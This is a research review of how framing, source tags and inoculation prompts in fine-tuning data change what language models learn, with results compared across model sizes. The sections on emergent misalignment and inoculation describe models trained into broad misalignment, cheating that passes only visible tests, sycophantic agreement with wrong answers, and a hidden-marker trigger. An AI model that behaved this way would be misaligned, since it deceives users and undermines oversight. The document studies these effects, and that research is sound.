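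Source labels are a common way to frame training data, and larger models also tend to be more sensitive to them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured how strongly vision-language models distinguish trusted news brands from distrusted ones. In the InternVL family, the range of credibility scores rose from 2.17 at 2B to 4.62 at 8B and 12.89 at 14B. But two 7B models from other families had ranges of 2.27 and 10.90, a difference the paper attributes mainly to pretraining data. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), repeating a claim distorted the models' usual ranking of sources, and telling them to weigh credibility restored that ranking only in the largest Llama model.

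The effect of social cues varies less regularly with model size. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that models of every size moved towards the user's opinion, though larger ones were better at keeping correct answers. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70B model was the least sensitive to such cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models between 7B and 14B. Size is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how a given model responds to a given framing.

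### From reading a frame to internalising it

Here, a model "reads" a frame if the frame changes its answers in the way the frame's meaning calls for. A model probably has to read a frame to internalise it. Suppose a model processes a request for code the same way whether or not the user mentions a security class. Each token of the flawed answer then has the same probability in both cases, training changes the weights in the same way, and frame uptake is zero.

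Fine-tuning might teach a model to use a framing phrase it previously ignored, so testing the untuned model can underestimate how much it will use the phrase by the end of training. A small model can also reach high uptake without using the frame's meaning, if the words act only as a trigger.

A model that can use framing in its prompt will not necessarily internalise that framing when fine-tuned on it. When the framing is in the prompt, the model's weights stay fixed, and the model can draw on the framing's words each time it produces a token. A neutral prompt after training doesn't contain those words, so what the model inferred from them can affect its answer only if training stored it in the weights. The training loss rewards predicting the response rather than storing the reason for it.

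When a model responds well to framing in the prompt, it can learn less from the framed examples. The derivative of the loss −log p with respect to the logit of the correct token is p − 1, so the gradient on that logit has size 1 − p. If the security-class framing raises the probability of a token in a flawed line of code from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. The smaller-update account of inoculation uses this to explain why the flaw stays out of the model's behaviour under neutral prompts. But the smaller gradient also leaves the model to learn little else from the example, including that flawed code belongs in a lesson on security.

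Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, observed something similar with facts. They invented 75 news items, such as the definition of a new operation called "addiplication", and tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B on what followed from them. The 0.5B and 1.5B models struggled even when the news was in the prompt. Models from 3B upwards did well in that setting but poorly after plain fine-tuning on the same items.

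Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the news worked much better. But when Park and colleagues placed the news item earlier in the same training conversation, the benefit almost disappeared at every model size. They call this contextual shadowing and attribute it to a lack of surprise, because the model can already predict the answer from the news item. The experiment involved facts rather than statements of purpose, so it supports the argument about framing only by analogy.

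In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse statements about fictional celebrities almost perfectly when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. When they had a model write out inferences from the data and added these to the training set, the fine-tuned model came close to its in-prompt performance. If framing works the same way, a model is more likely to internalise it when the training text states its implications than when the model has to infer them.

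A model can recognise what the framing in its prompt means and still not act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record about 99 to 100% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed their final choices by at most 4 percentage points. An experimenter comparing uptake across sizes therefore needs to measure how much the framing changes each untuned model's answers, as well as whether the model can explain the framing when asked. If a small model's answers barely change, low uptake may only mean that it did not register the framing. If the framing changes a small and a large model's answers equally and uptake still differs, the difference must come from what happens during training.

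## Experiments with synthetic documents and source tags

In 2023, two groups of researchers built artificial datasets to study whether a model can use information from its training when the prompt doesn't mention it. The claim that this ability, called out-of-context reasoning, grows with model size comes from their results. One group wrote documents about fictional chatbots and tested whether models could act as those chatbots. The other attached meaningless labels to statements and tested whether a model would learn more from statements with one label than from statements with another. Only the labels are a form of framing, but the chatbot experiment is also relevant because a model could hardly internalise a framing without out-of-context reasoning.

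### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a single task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka answers everything with the sentence "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The fine-tuning documents describe these chatbots but include no examples of their answers. The test prompt names a chatbot and gives an input, and the model writes the reply. Before fine-tuning, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 2% on average across the seven tasks.

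Training on 300 copies of each description did not help. The same model reached at most 6% accuracy, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference from the untrained model to noise in the automatic grading of one task. When they instead trained on 300 ChatGPT paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17% without any demonstrations. Adding 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots, whose tasks were not in the test, raised it to 37%. Demonstrations without paraphrases left accuracy at the level of the untrained model.

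Framing that repeats a fixed sentence in every example is closer to the 300 copies, so a model may memorise it without being able to use it. The security-class control varies its wording, which makes it closer to the paraphrases.

The table shows accuracy by model size after training on paraphrases and demonstrations. The last column, calculated from the results for each task, excludes Quokka because a model can perform that task by reciting a sentence from the training documents.

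| Model | All seven chatbots | Without Quokka (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 0.4B | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 14% | 3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-3 175B | 37% | 27% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 23% | 11% |

The two smallest GPT-3 models do little except recite Quokka's sentence, which looks like mimicry. In LLaMA-1, the small gain from 7B to 13B comes entirely from Quokka, and average accuracy on the other six tasks falls slightly. The evidence for a size trend therefore comes from the four GPT-3 models, and mostly from the step from 1.3B to 6.7B. Berglund and colleagues found a similar rise with a separate task set, but they picked those tasks partly because the 6.7B model could do them when the instructions were in the prompt.

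Most of the gain from 1.3B to 6.7B comes from the calling-code and antonym tasks, where accuracy rose from about zero to about 40%. A small model may fail there because it can't give Zimbabwe's calling code, even if it has learned what Aardvark does. To test this, Berglund and colleagues put the task description in the prompt, after a few unrelated worked examples. Smaller models did worse in that condition too, so part of the rise in the table reflects ability at the tasks themselves. Accuracy was consistently higher with the description in the prompt than after fine-tuning, and the gap widened from GPT-3 6.7B to 175B. The ratio between the two accuracies followed no consistent pattern.

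Model size mattered much less for remembering the descriptions than for acting on them. With enough data, even the smallest models could answer unfamiliar forms of the question of what a chatbot does, though larger models needed fewer examples. An experimenter who only asks fine-tuned models what a framing said could therefore find almost no effect of size, even though a test of behaviour would find a large one.

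Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the test prompt. It rose with model size under each of five prompts, but the 175B model's score ranged from 19% to 42% across them. When a worked example from one of the demonstrated chatbots came before the question, the 175B model scored only 5 to 8%, compared with 3 to 5% for the 0.4B model. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced accuracy less, with only a modest drop even when it made up 80% of the training data.

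Naming the chatbot in the prompt makes the test easier, because the documents describing its task use the same name. In the two-hop version, the prompt uses only an alias, as in the earlier Latent AI example. The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-1 13B. GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs under one prompt, but on the other tasks only two of the prompts produced any success. Internalising the security-class framing is closer to the two-hop version, since a question about money shares few words with a request for vulnerable code.

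A model with low accuracy may still have stored the description. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues took LLaMA-1 7B models already trained on chatbot documents and trained them further with a reward for positive film reviews. The reward was much larger for answers in German, but the prompt, which asked how Pangolin would respond, did not mention this. Models trained on the Pangolin documents wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, while models trained without them never discovered the larger reward. Similarly, a framing with little visible effect on responses to neutral prompts might leave information in the model that later training brings out.

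### When descriptions compete with examples

The chatbot data had no examples of Pangolin answering in English, so nothing contradicted the descriptions. Framed fine-tuning data usually contain a conflict, because the examples demonstrate a behaviour that the framing implies shouldn't spread. Meinke and Evans (2023) studied such a conflict in *Tell, don't show* and found much less benefit from model size.

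They trained models on short profiles of teachers. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Some countries had no profiles, and for these the training data included statements that could contradict the regional pattern, such as a claim that almost all teachers in Italy are women. The effect of the statements is a difference in log-odds:

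shift = log[P(stated gender) / P(other gender)] after training with the statements − the same quantity after training without them

The third column of the table converts each shift into a probability, starting from 20%. A model that followed the statements completely would end near 90%. The last column gives the shift when the statements used words such as "women" and "men" instead of "female" and "male", which the profiles used.

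| Model | Shift | A 20% chance becomes | Shift without "male" and "female" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 0.4B | 0.31 | 25% | 0.02 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 0.18 | 23% | 0.13 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.36 | 26% | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.52 | 30% | 0.35 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.46 | 52% | 1.06 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.99 | 40% | 0.37 |

Based on the chatbot results, Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, but they found no strong evidence of this. In GPT-3, the shift rose only from 0.31 to 0.52 as the parameter count increased more than 400-fold, with a dip at 1.3B. The larger Llama-2 model shifted less than the smaller one, and both shifted more than the largest GPT-3.

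The trend within GPT-3 is clearer when the statements avoid "male" and "female", so that a model can't succeed just by associating the word "female" with Italy. The shift then starts near zero and rises with each increase in model size. However, the trend nearly disappears when the training data also include accurate statements about the countries in the profiles, which provide evidence that such statements help to predict the profiles. The four shifts are then 0.31, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.38. Perhaps the smallest model could use the statements all along but had too little evidence that they were useful.

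Meinke and Evans also cite Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training examples influence a model's output, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were influenced more by examples related in meaning to the prompt, while smaller ones depended more on examples that shared strings of text with it. This finding fits the results without "male" and "female" better than it fits the original results.

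In a smaller experiment, Meinke and Evans trained the 7B chat version of Llama-2 to refuse medical questions, but added statements to the training data that the model should answer questions about particular body parts. The statements shifted the log-odds in the stated direction by 0.58 on average, which would raise a 1% chance of answering to just under 2%. Statements in the training data can therefore affect behaviour even when the examples show the opposite, but in this model the examples had far more influence.

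### Labels that a model learns to rely on

A source label identifies where a statement comes from but gives no instruction, so the model has to learn how reliable the source is. Berglund and colleagues tested this with 60 invented chatbots and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that matched those from one of the two sources. The model then had to state what each of the other 20 chatbots does.

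GPT-3 175B gave the TechNews version in 98% of cases when TechNews had been right about all 40, 100% when it had been right about 90% of them, 92% at 75%, and 60% at 50%. However, the model only had to recall the description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's version were inconclusive. The test also used only one model size.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner demonstration of implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how strongly a model later absorbs text with a given label. The experiments separate the stage in which a model learns about the labels from the stage in which the labels affect what it learns.

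The first stage used questions and answers about famous people, with a random alias such as "xyz" in place of each name. It also included definitions linking aliases to people, each beginning with one of two tags made of random characters. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. For instance, if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers would describe xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag always linked the alias to the wrong person.

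The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the person in the definition. A model that had learned nothing about the tags would do equally well on both groups.

Pythia 2.8B did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant, and they plot it without giving a number. It was larger when they asked for the person's name than when they asked for facts such as an occupation. Better memorisation doesn't explain the difference, because the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Copying from the prompt, the effect that Kukreja and colleagues measured, doesn't explain it either, because the test questions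 did not contain the tags.

The strength of the effect depended on how well the tag predicted accuracy in the first stage. When half the definitions with each tag were accurate, the model treated the tags alike. When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were accurate, the tag influenced the answers more than whether a particular definition agreed with the training questions. The model then often answered according to a false definition because it carried the usually reliable tag.

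The model named the people in new definitions more accurately when the definitions carried a third tag it had never seen than when they carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. The reliable tag gave higher accuracy when they combined the two training stages, so which tag does better may depend on the order of training.

### A threshold that depends on the task

In Pythia, implicit meta-learning first became noticeable at 1B parameters, and larger models showed more of it. It also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, but only the largest showed it on a harder dataset about films, books and other creative works.

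Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this trend because the task requires facts that small models may not have learned. Learning that an alias stands for Socrates helps a model predict where the alias lived only if it has already learned where Socrates lived. The higher threshold on the harder dataset fits this explanation, so prior knowledge could account for much of the trend.

They also ran a version of the experiment that needed no prior knowledge. They trained a transformer from scratch with the Pythia-70M architecture, which has only 19 million parameters outside its token embeddings. Aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. The effect was weak but highly significant over 50 runs. They also found it in an image classifier with 28.6 million parameters. The 1B threshold therefore applies to the questions about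 famous people, not to implicit meta-learning in general.

When the number task had more than the original 12 training questions for each alias, the tiny model could easily reach 99% accuracy on new questions, and accurate definitions no longer made a difference in either stage. Framing may likewise make little difference if the request alone is enough to predict the flawed answer, because the framing would then do little to reduce the loss, and training would do little to teach the model to use it.

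Unlike "this claim is false", random tags have no meaning before the experiment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues briefly tested tags that already had a meaning by skipping the first stage and using "is" and "is not". The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked whom an alias stood for, but showed no such advantage when asked about attributes such as the person's country. This probably wasn't because the model couldn't process "not", since most of the tag experiments used Pythia 2.8B, which responded strongly to the word in the prompt tests described earlier. The model may have learned that a name and an alias don't match without applying that to other facts about the person.

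### How a label could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the first stage makes the gradients for reliable definitions agree with those for related questions. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would increase the loss most steeply, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After one small step on a definition, the loss on a question about the same alias changes by approximately

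change in question loss ≈ −η × (g_definition · g_question)

η is the learning rate, and g_definition and g_question are the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the product is zero, so the model can memorise the definition without answering any better. A tag could affect how useful a definition is even when the model learns the definition's text equally well with either tag.

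To check this, the researchers trained on the first stage only, then measured the average cosine similarity of the two gradients on second-stage definitions and questions. Cosine similarity compares the gradients' directions and ignores their lengths. It was higher for the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts, and so was the average product of the gradients. The squared distance between the gradients was not smaller for the reliable tag, probably because the gradients for reliable definitions were longer.

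It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches, as is usual, favours weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this effect is stronger with smaller batches. Consistent with this, implicit meta-learning in Pythia 2.8B weakened as the batches grew and effectively disappeared when each batch held almost the whole dataset. But accuracy on every kind of question fell at the same time, so the effect may have disappeared because the model learned less overall. In Pythia 1B, the trend may have reversed at the smallest batch size. Using larger batches for larger models could therefore hide an effect of model size or create a false one.

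Another explanation is that the model stores which tag came with an alias and uses the definition accordingly when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity during a question. The classifier failed with the standard word order, which makes this explanation less likely. If framing works in the same way, it may affect what a model absorbs without being easy to detect in the model's internal activity.

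Researchers have also tried to train this kind of learning deliberately. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes a method for finding starting weights from which fine-tuning on a text has the same effect on later answers as putting the text in the prompt. For example, after fine-tuning on the sentence "Bob works at Best Buy", the model should be able to say whether Bob works at an electronics store. The training target is the model's answers when the text is in its prompt, because prompting almost always worked better than fine-tuning in that setting.

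Pretraining could act as a very large first stage, since ordinary text contains many cues about whether a source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect implicit meta-learning to become more common as models and datasets grow, but they have shown it only on toy datasets.

### Implications that no document states

The chatbot descriptions and alias definitions state the facts the model needs, but a framing often leaves its main implication unstated, and a model may have to infer it from many examples. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can do this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities whose names were replaced with labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The model had to combine many distances to identify a labelled city, and it named the right one 56% of the time on average.

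In another task, models were trained on coin flips and asked how biased the coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models had to draw on many training examples to answer. Accuracy was low, but models trained on the more biased coin assigned a higher probability to the larger bias. This difference was enough to tell which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models and all eight fine-tuned GPT-4 models.

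GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there wasn't simply a closer fit to the data. But OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, and their architectures and fine-tuning methods may differ. The researchers also chose the training settings using only GPT-3.5 and ran fewer fine-tunes of GPT-4. They conclude only that the ability may improve with scale.

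Treutlein and colleagues compared the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models and found no consistent advantage for either size across all the tests. They trained the models to compute whether sums of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, were odd or even. The 8B model was better at stating a variable's value when asked directly, while the 70B model was better at using the value to fill in a string or choose which branch of a program to run. As with the GPT-3 chatbots, the apparent effect of size depends on whether the model has to state a fact or use it.

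Fine-tuned models can also make inferences across a dataset when prompting fails. On all five tasks, GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 training examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on three. Fine-tuning had the advantage of many more examples, up to 32,000 on the odd-or-even task. A prompt test can therefore miss what a model would learn from data whose purpose becomes clear only across thousands of examples. It is more informative when each example states the purpose outright.

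Work on newer models doesn't suggest that scale alone closes the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on plain statements. In the *New News* experiments described earlier, this fine-tuning worked poorly even at 32B parameters, while training on questions and answers helped, much as paraphrases had helped GPT-3. If framing behaves similarly, how the training data express the framing's implications could matter more than a tenfold difference in model size.

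### The reversal curse

The order of words in a document can also prevent a model from using what it learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the test, which uses invented celebrities. For example, a model is trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and then asked who directed the film. The model is no more likely to give the correct name than a random word.

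Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping units such as names intact.

The training objective also matters. On one reversal task in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a GLM model reached about 80% accuracy while a Llama model scored zero, and a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a later model, still had the reversal problem after ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't isolate model size, but they suggest that a larger model trained in the same way could have the same weakness.

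The failure isn't universal, though. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to compute the outputs of simple functions, and it could then work out the input from an output. They suggest that the model already knew how to invert such functions, whereas a link between an invented person and an invented film gives it no general rule to apply. A model might likewise reason back more easily from a familiar purpose, such as teaching security, than from an arbitrary tag.

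Word order affected the tag experiments too. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the person's name before the alias, then gave the alias and asked for the name, accuracy was very poor and the tags made no difference, as the reversal curse would predict. With the alias first, the name second and the tag last, the tag still had no effect on answers about the name and only a weak effect on answers about other facts. A disclaimer at the end of a document may therefore have less effect than the same disclaimer at the start. If researchers compared models of several sizes using only documents with a late disclaimer, they could find low uptake at every size and wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter.

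## Fine-tuning experiments that change only the framing

Other experiments use framing in ordinary language instead of random tags, and vary it while keeping the answers the same. Any difference between the trained models then comes from the framing or from chance variation between training runs. Nearly all of these experiments used one model or a few of similar size, so they can show that framing matters, and sometimes which part of it matters, but not how its effect changes with scale.

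### Insecure code for a class

In the original work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues included a control in which the user requests insecure code for an educational purpose. Models trained on this control did not become broadly misaligned, but models trained on requests without the educational purpose did. The answers contained insecure code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment.

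Tan and colleagues later found that models trained with the educational framing wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. The framing had kept the harm from spreading to other subjects, but if the test requests mentioned no class, the models had not learned to write insecure code only when a teacher asked for it.

The same split appears in models that Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without that prompt, the models still wrote highly insecure code on requests like those in training, and did so to a lesser degree on other programming problems, but they almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions. Frame uptake in the same model would therefore be close to 0 for insecure code and close to 1 for broad misalignment, so a comparison between model sizes has to measure the same behaviour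 at each size.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the coding habit survives because their prompt describes malice in general, not flawed code. That explanation doesn't apply to the educational framing, which describes the code and not malice. If an instruction mainly suppressed whatever it asked for, this framing should have made insecure code rarer. The result fits role inference better, because the cybersecurity class gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing the code. However, Tan and colleagues regard the educational framing as a form of inoculation, partly because mentioning a cybersecurity class brought back some of the misalignment.

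### Learning one habit out of two

Tan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment using school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Plain fine-tuning taught a model both habits. They then inoculated GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B against one habit at a time by asking for it in every training example. The table shows how often the Qwen model displayed one habit without the other under two test prompts, the standard "You are a helpful assistant." and the same sentence followed by "Be concise."

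| System prompt in training | English in capitals, standard prompt | Spanish without capitals, standard prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise" | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The figures in the first row are low because that model learned both habits together. The 75% in the second row refers to answers in English capitals, a combination that appeared in no training example. The instruction about capitals worked almost perfectly, but the one about Spanish worked much less well under the standard prompt, where 61% of answers showed either both habits or neither.

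Adding two words to the test prompt raised the success rate of the Spanish instruction from 35% to 75%. A difference that large could easily hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one, so comparing sizes would need several neutral prompts.

GPT-4.1 also learned the two habits selectively, except that the instruction about Spanish made it learn to write in capitals less strongly too, which did not happen with the 7B model. This difference isn't evidence about scale, because GPT-4.1's size is unknown and the two experiments used different data and test prompts.

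Framing part of a dataset can also change what the model learns from the rest. GPT-4.1 trained on an even mix of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. When trained on a similar mix of German and Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B assigned high probability to answers in the unframed language after fewer than 50 training steps.

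### Sentences that fit the behaviour

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same insecure code under four system prompts to test whether any fixed sentence would work as well as an inoculation prompt. If so, inoculation would only be tying the behaviour to a cue.

| System prompt in training | What it describes | Protects against broad misalignment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant is malicious and evil | The broad trait | Yes |
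| The assistant's code often has subtle errors, but it is helpful and harmless otherwise | The flaw in the answers | Yes |
| Users often ask the assistant for code, and it is helpful and harmless outside code | The task without the flaw | No |
| A meaningless marker | Nothing | No |

The prompt about the task is worded much like the prompt about subtle errors, and like the other prompts it was present in training and absent at test. If the model had learned to misbehave only when the sentence was present, the two prompts should have given the same protection. They did not, which counts against the simplest form of the conditioning account. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, however, warns that an arbitrary sentence can suppress a trait, so whether conditioning explains the protection may depend on the dataset.

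The same statement about malice also protected against misalignment from two other datasets, both of which had made GPT-4.1 somewhat misaligned without it. One contained answers that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and the other contained odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats even the harmless data as a sign of ill intent, and that the prompt accounts for that apparent intent. They saw the same protection in GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

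A framing also has to fit the dataset as a whole. Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 insecure code answers, each with an unusual marker in its prompt, with 6,000 secure ones that had no marker. The trained model was misaligned only when the marker appeared. A system prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when an unusual token is present largely removed the marker's effect, even though it didn't name the marker. The prompt describing the assistant as evil unconditionally did much less, although it had worked when all the code was insecure.

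In a further experiment, whether a system prompt worked depended on what the model had learned earlier. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German with the system prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish with "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with one of three system prompts and checked which language it used with "You are Bob".

| First stage | System prompt with the German answers | Language used as Bob |
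| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | "You are a helpful assistant." | German |
| Yes | "You always speak German." | Spanish |
| Yes | "You are Alice." | Spanish |
| No | "You are Alice." | German |

"You are Alice" kept German from spreading only when the model already associated Alice with German. The comparison isn't perfect, because leaving out the first stage also removes Bob's training in Spanish, but the first row shows that this training alone didn't keep German from spreading to Bob.

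A version with Spanish and capital letters gave less consistent results. "You are Bob", which the model associated with Spanish, worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice", which it associated with capital letters, was much less effective than a direct instruction to use them. A learned association can therefore work about as well as an explicit instruction, but not reliably.

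These controls show that the sentence must be related to the behaviour, but not that the model inferred what the sentence implies. A prompt about subtle errors makes flawed code more probable before any training, so the smaller-update account predicts the same protection.

### Where single words matter

Other results fit poorly with the idea that the framing's effect depends on its meaning. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these lists raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%, an example of subliminal learning. Stating in the training prompts that the assistant loves owls prevented the increase, and so did stating that it hates owls, but stating that it loves birds did not.

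If the model used the meaning of the framing, an instruction to love birds should have explained the data better than an instruction to hate owls. Window shifting also makes the wrong prediction, because an assistant told to hate owls should rarely name the owl as its favourite, which would leave more for training to add. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give the word "owl" more prominence.

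It may matter more that the training answers were numbers and never mentioned an animal. Earlier work cited in the paper found that an instruction to prefer owls makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. An instruction to hate owls might favour some of the same numbers, in which case training would have less to change.

Small changes in wording also affected the results for insecure code. Both prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero. "You are evil" had much less effect, although it implies nearly the same thing about the assistant.

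Sensitivity to wording can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. A small model might respond weakly to "evil" and strongly to "malicious", while a large model responds strongly to both. If researchers tested only "evil", framing would appear to have a strong effect only in the large model, but if they tested only "malicious", it would appear to work equally well at both sizes. Testing several paraphrases at each size would show how much the result depends on the wording.

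### Four tasks on four kinds of model

Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on more practical tasks, each with a different type of unwanted behaviour. Their models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, except for Mixtral Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with about 47 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active.

| Task | Models | Unwanted behaviour in the answers | Framing that helped | Framing that helped little or not at all |
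| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python problems | Qwen 2 7B base, Mixtral Instruct | Code that passes only the visible test | A request for code that works only on that test | A request to avoid C# |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Higher scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | A statement that such reviews score higher | The same statement about food or shoe size |
| Greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Always agreeing with the user's solution | "Behave as if the above solution is correct." | "Respond as if the above solution is correct." |
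| Replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive but abusive replies | A request for a very mean reply | A request for a reply that triggers a moderation system |

For the reviews, Wichers and colleagues reversed the pattern at test time, so a model that relied on ambiance scored badly. The best framing recovered most of the accuracy lost through training on the misleading data. On the Python problems, the Qwen model did better after training with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before training, even though every training answer was a cheat. The model could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers.

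The mathematics task comes closest to the educational framing. The user's solution was correct in every training example, so agreeing was the right response. Agreement became harmful only at test time, when the model also agreed with wrong solutions. One framing stated that the solution was correct, which gives the assistant a good reason to agree without any instruction to flatter. Most framings of this kind reduced agreement with wrong solutions. A model of 2 billion parameters can evidently benefit from framing that justifies an answer, although this result doesn't show whether it absorbed the reason or learned a trigger.

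The effect was also narrow. Telling the same model to praise the user reduced the praise it later gave but mostly left its agreement with wrong solutions unchanged or increased it. An instruction to say that the user was correct also did poorly. This fits the idea that framing suppresses what it describes. It also makes the educational control more unusual, because the framing there described the code, yet the broader harm disappeared.

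Before fine-tuning, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour, and compared this with how well the instruction protected against that behaviour when used in training. The correlation was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for the mathematics task and for the Python problems with Mixtral. Based on the squares of these correlations, elicitation can account for about a third to four fifths of the variation. In Mixtral, a worked example of cheating brought out no cheating before training but still protected well, so something besides prior elicitation must contribute.

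Preliminary runs on the Python and Reddit tasks also suggested that inoculation protects less when training lasts longer. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training eventually overrides the model's initial understanding of the instruction. If larger models fit the same data in fewer steps, training every model for the same number of steps could weaken the framing more in the larger ones. Stopping each model at the same training loss would be one way to check this.

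The four tasks can't be read as a series by size, because the task and the framing change along with the model.

### One training run for each framing

Most of the inoculation results average over at least three training runs. *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a framing experiment without such repetition. Abouzahra trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as an agent that must suspend actions such as purchase orders when the evidence for them no longer holds or permission for them ends, and leave other actions alone.

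Three versions of the model were trained on the same cases and answers but with different system prompts. The neutral prompt contained the full policy with worked examples. The checklist prompt added a procedure for applying the policy, and the named prompt included the same procedure and named it in the introduction. All three versions were tested under the named prompt. The table shows their agreement with the correct decisions and the share of episodes in which they proposed a forbidden action. The first set of test cases resembles the training cases, and the other two contain new patterns.

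| System prompt in training | Agreement: familiar patterns | Agreement: new patterns | Agreement: new combinations | Forbidden proposals: familiar patterns | Forbidden proposals: new patterns | Forbidden proposals: new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 82.5% | 88.0% | 80.8% | 50.0% | 31% | 55% |
| Checklist | 82.7% | 88.1% | 81.3% | 48.7% | 19% | 47% |
| Named checklist | 83.8% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 30% | 53% |

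On new patterns, the named version agrees with the policy 4.1 points more often than the neutral one, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.7 points. That interval accounts only for the choice of test cases. Abouzahra trained each version once, so the variation between runs with the same prompt is unknown. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a gap of 4.1 points could plausibly arise by chance.

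The pattern of results also gives reason for doubt. Adding the whole procedure raised agreement on new patterns by only 0.2 points, while adding a name to it raised agreement by another 3.9. Different versions made the fewest forbidden proposals on different sets of cases. Abouzahra therefore claims neither that the framing helped nor that the versions are equivalent. Using the named prompt at test time probably explains little of the gap, since varying the test prompt changed any one version's agreement by at most 1.7 points.

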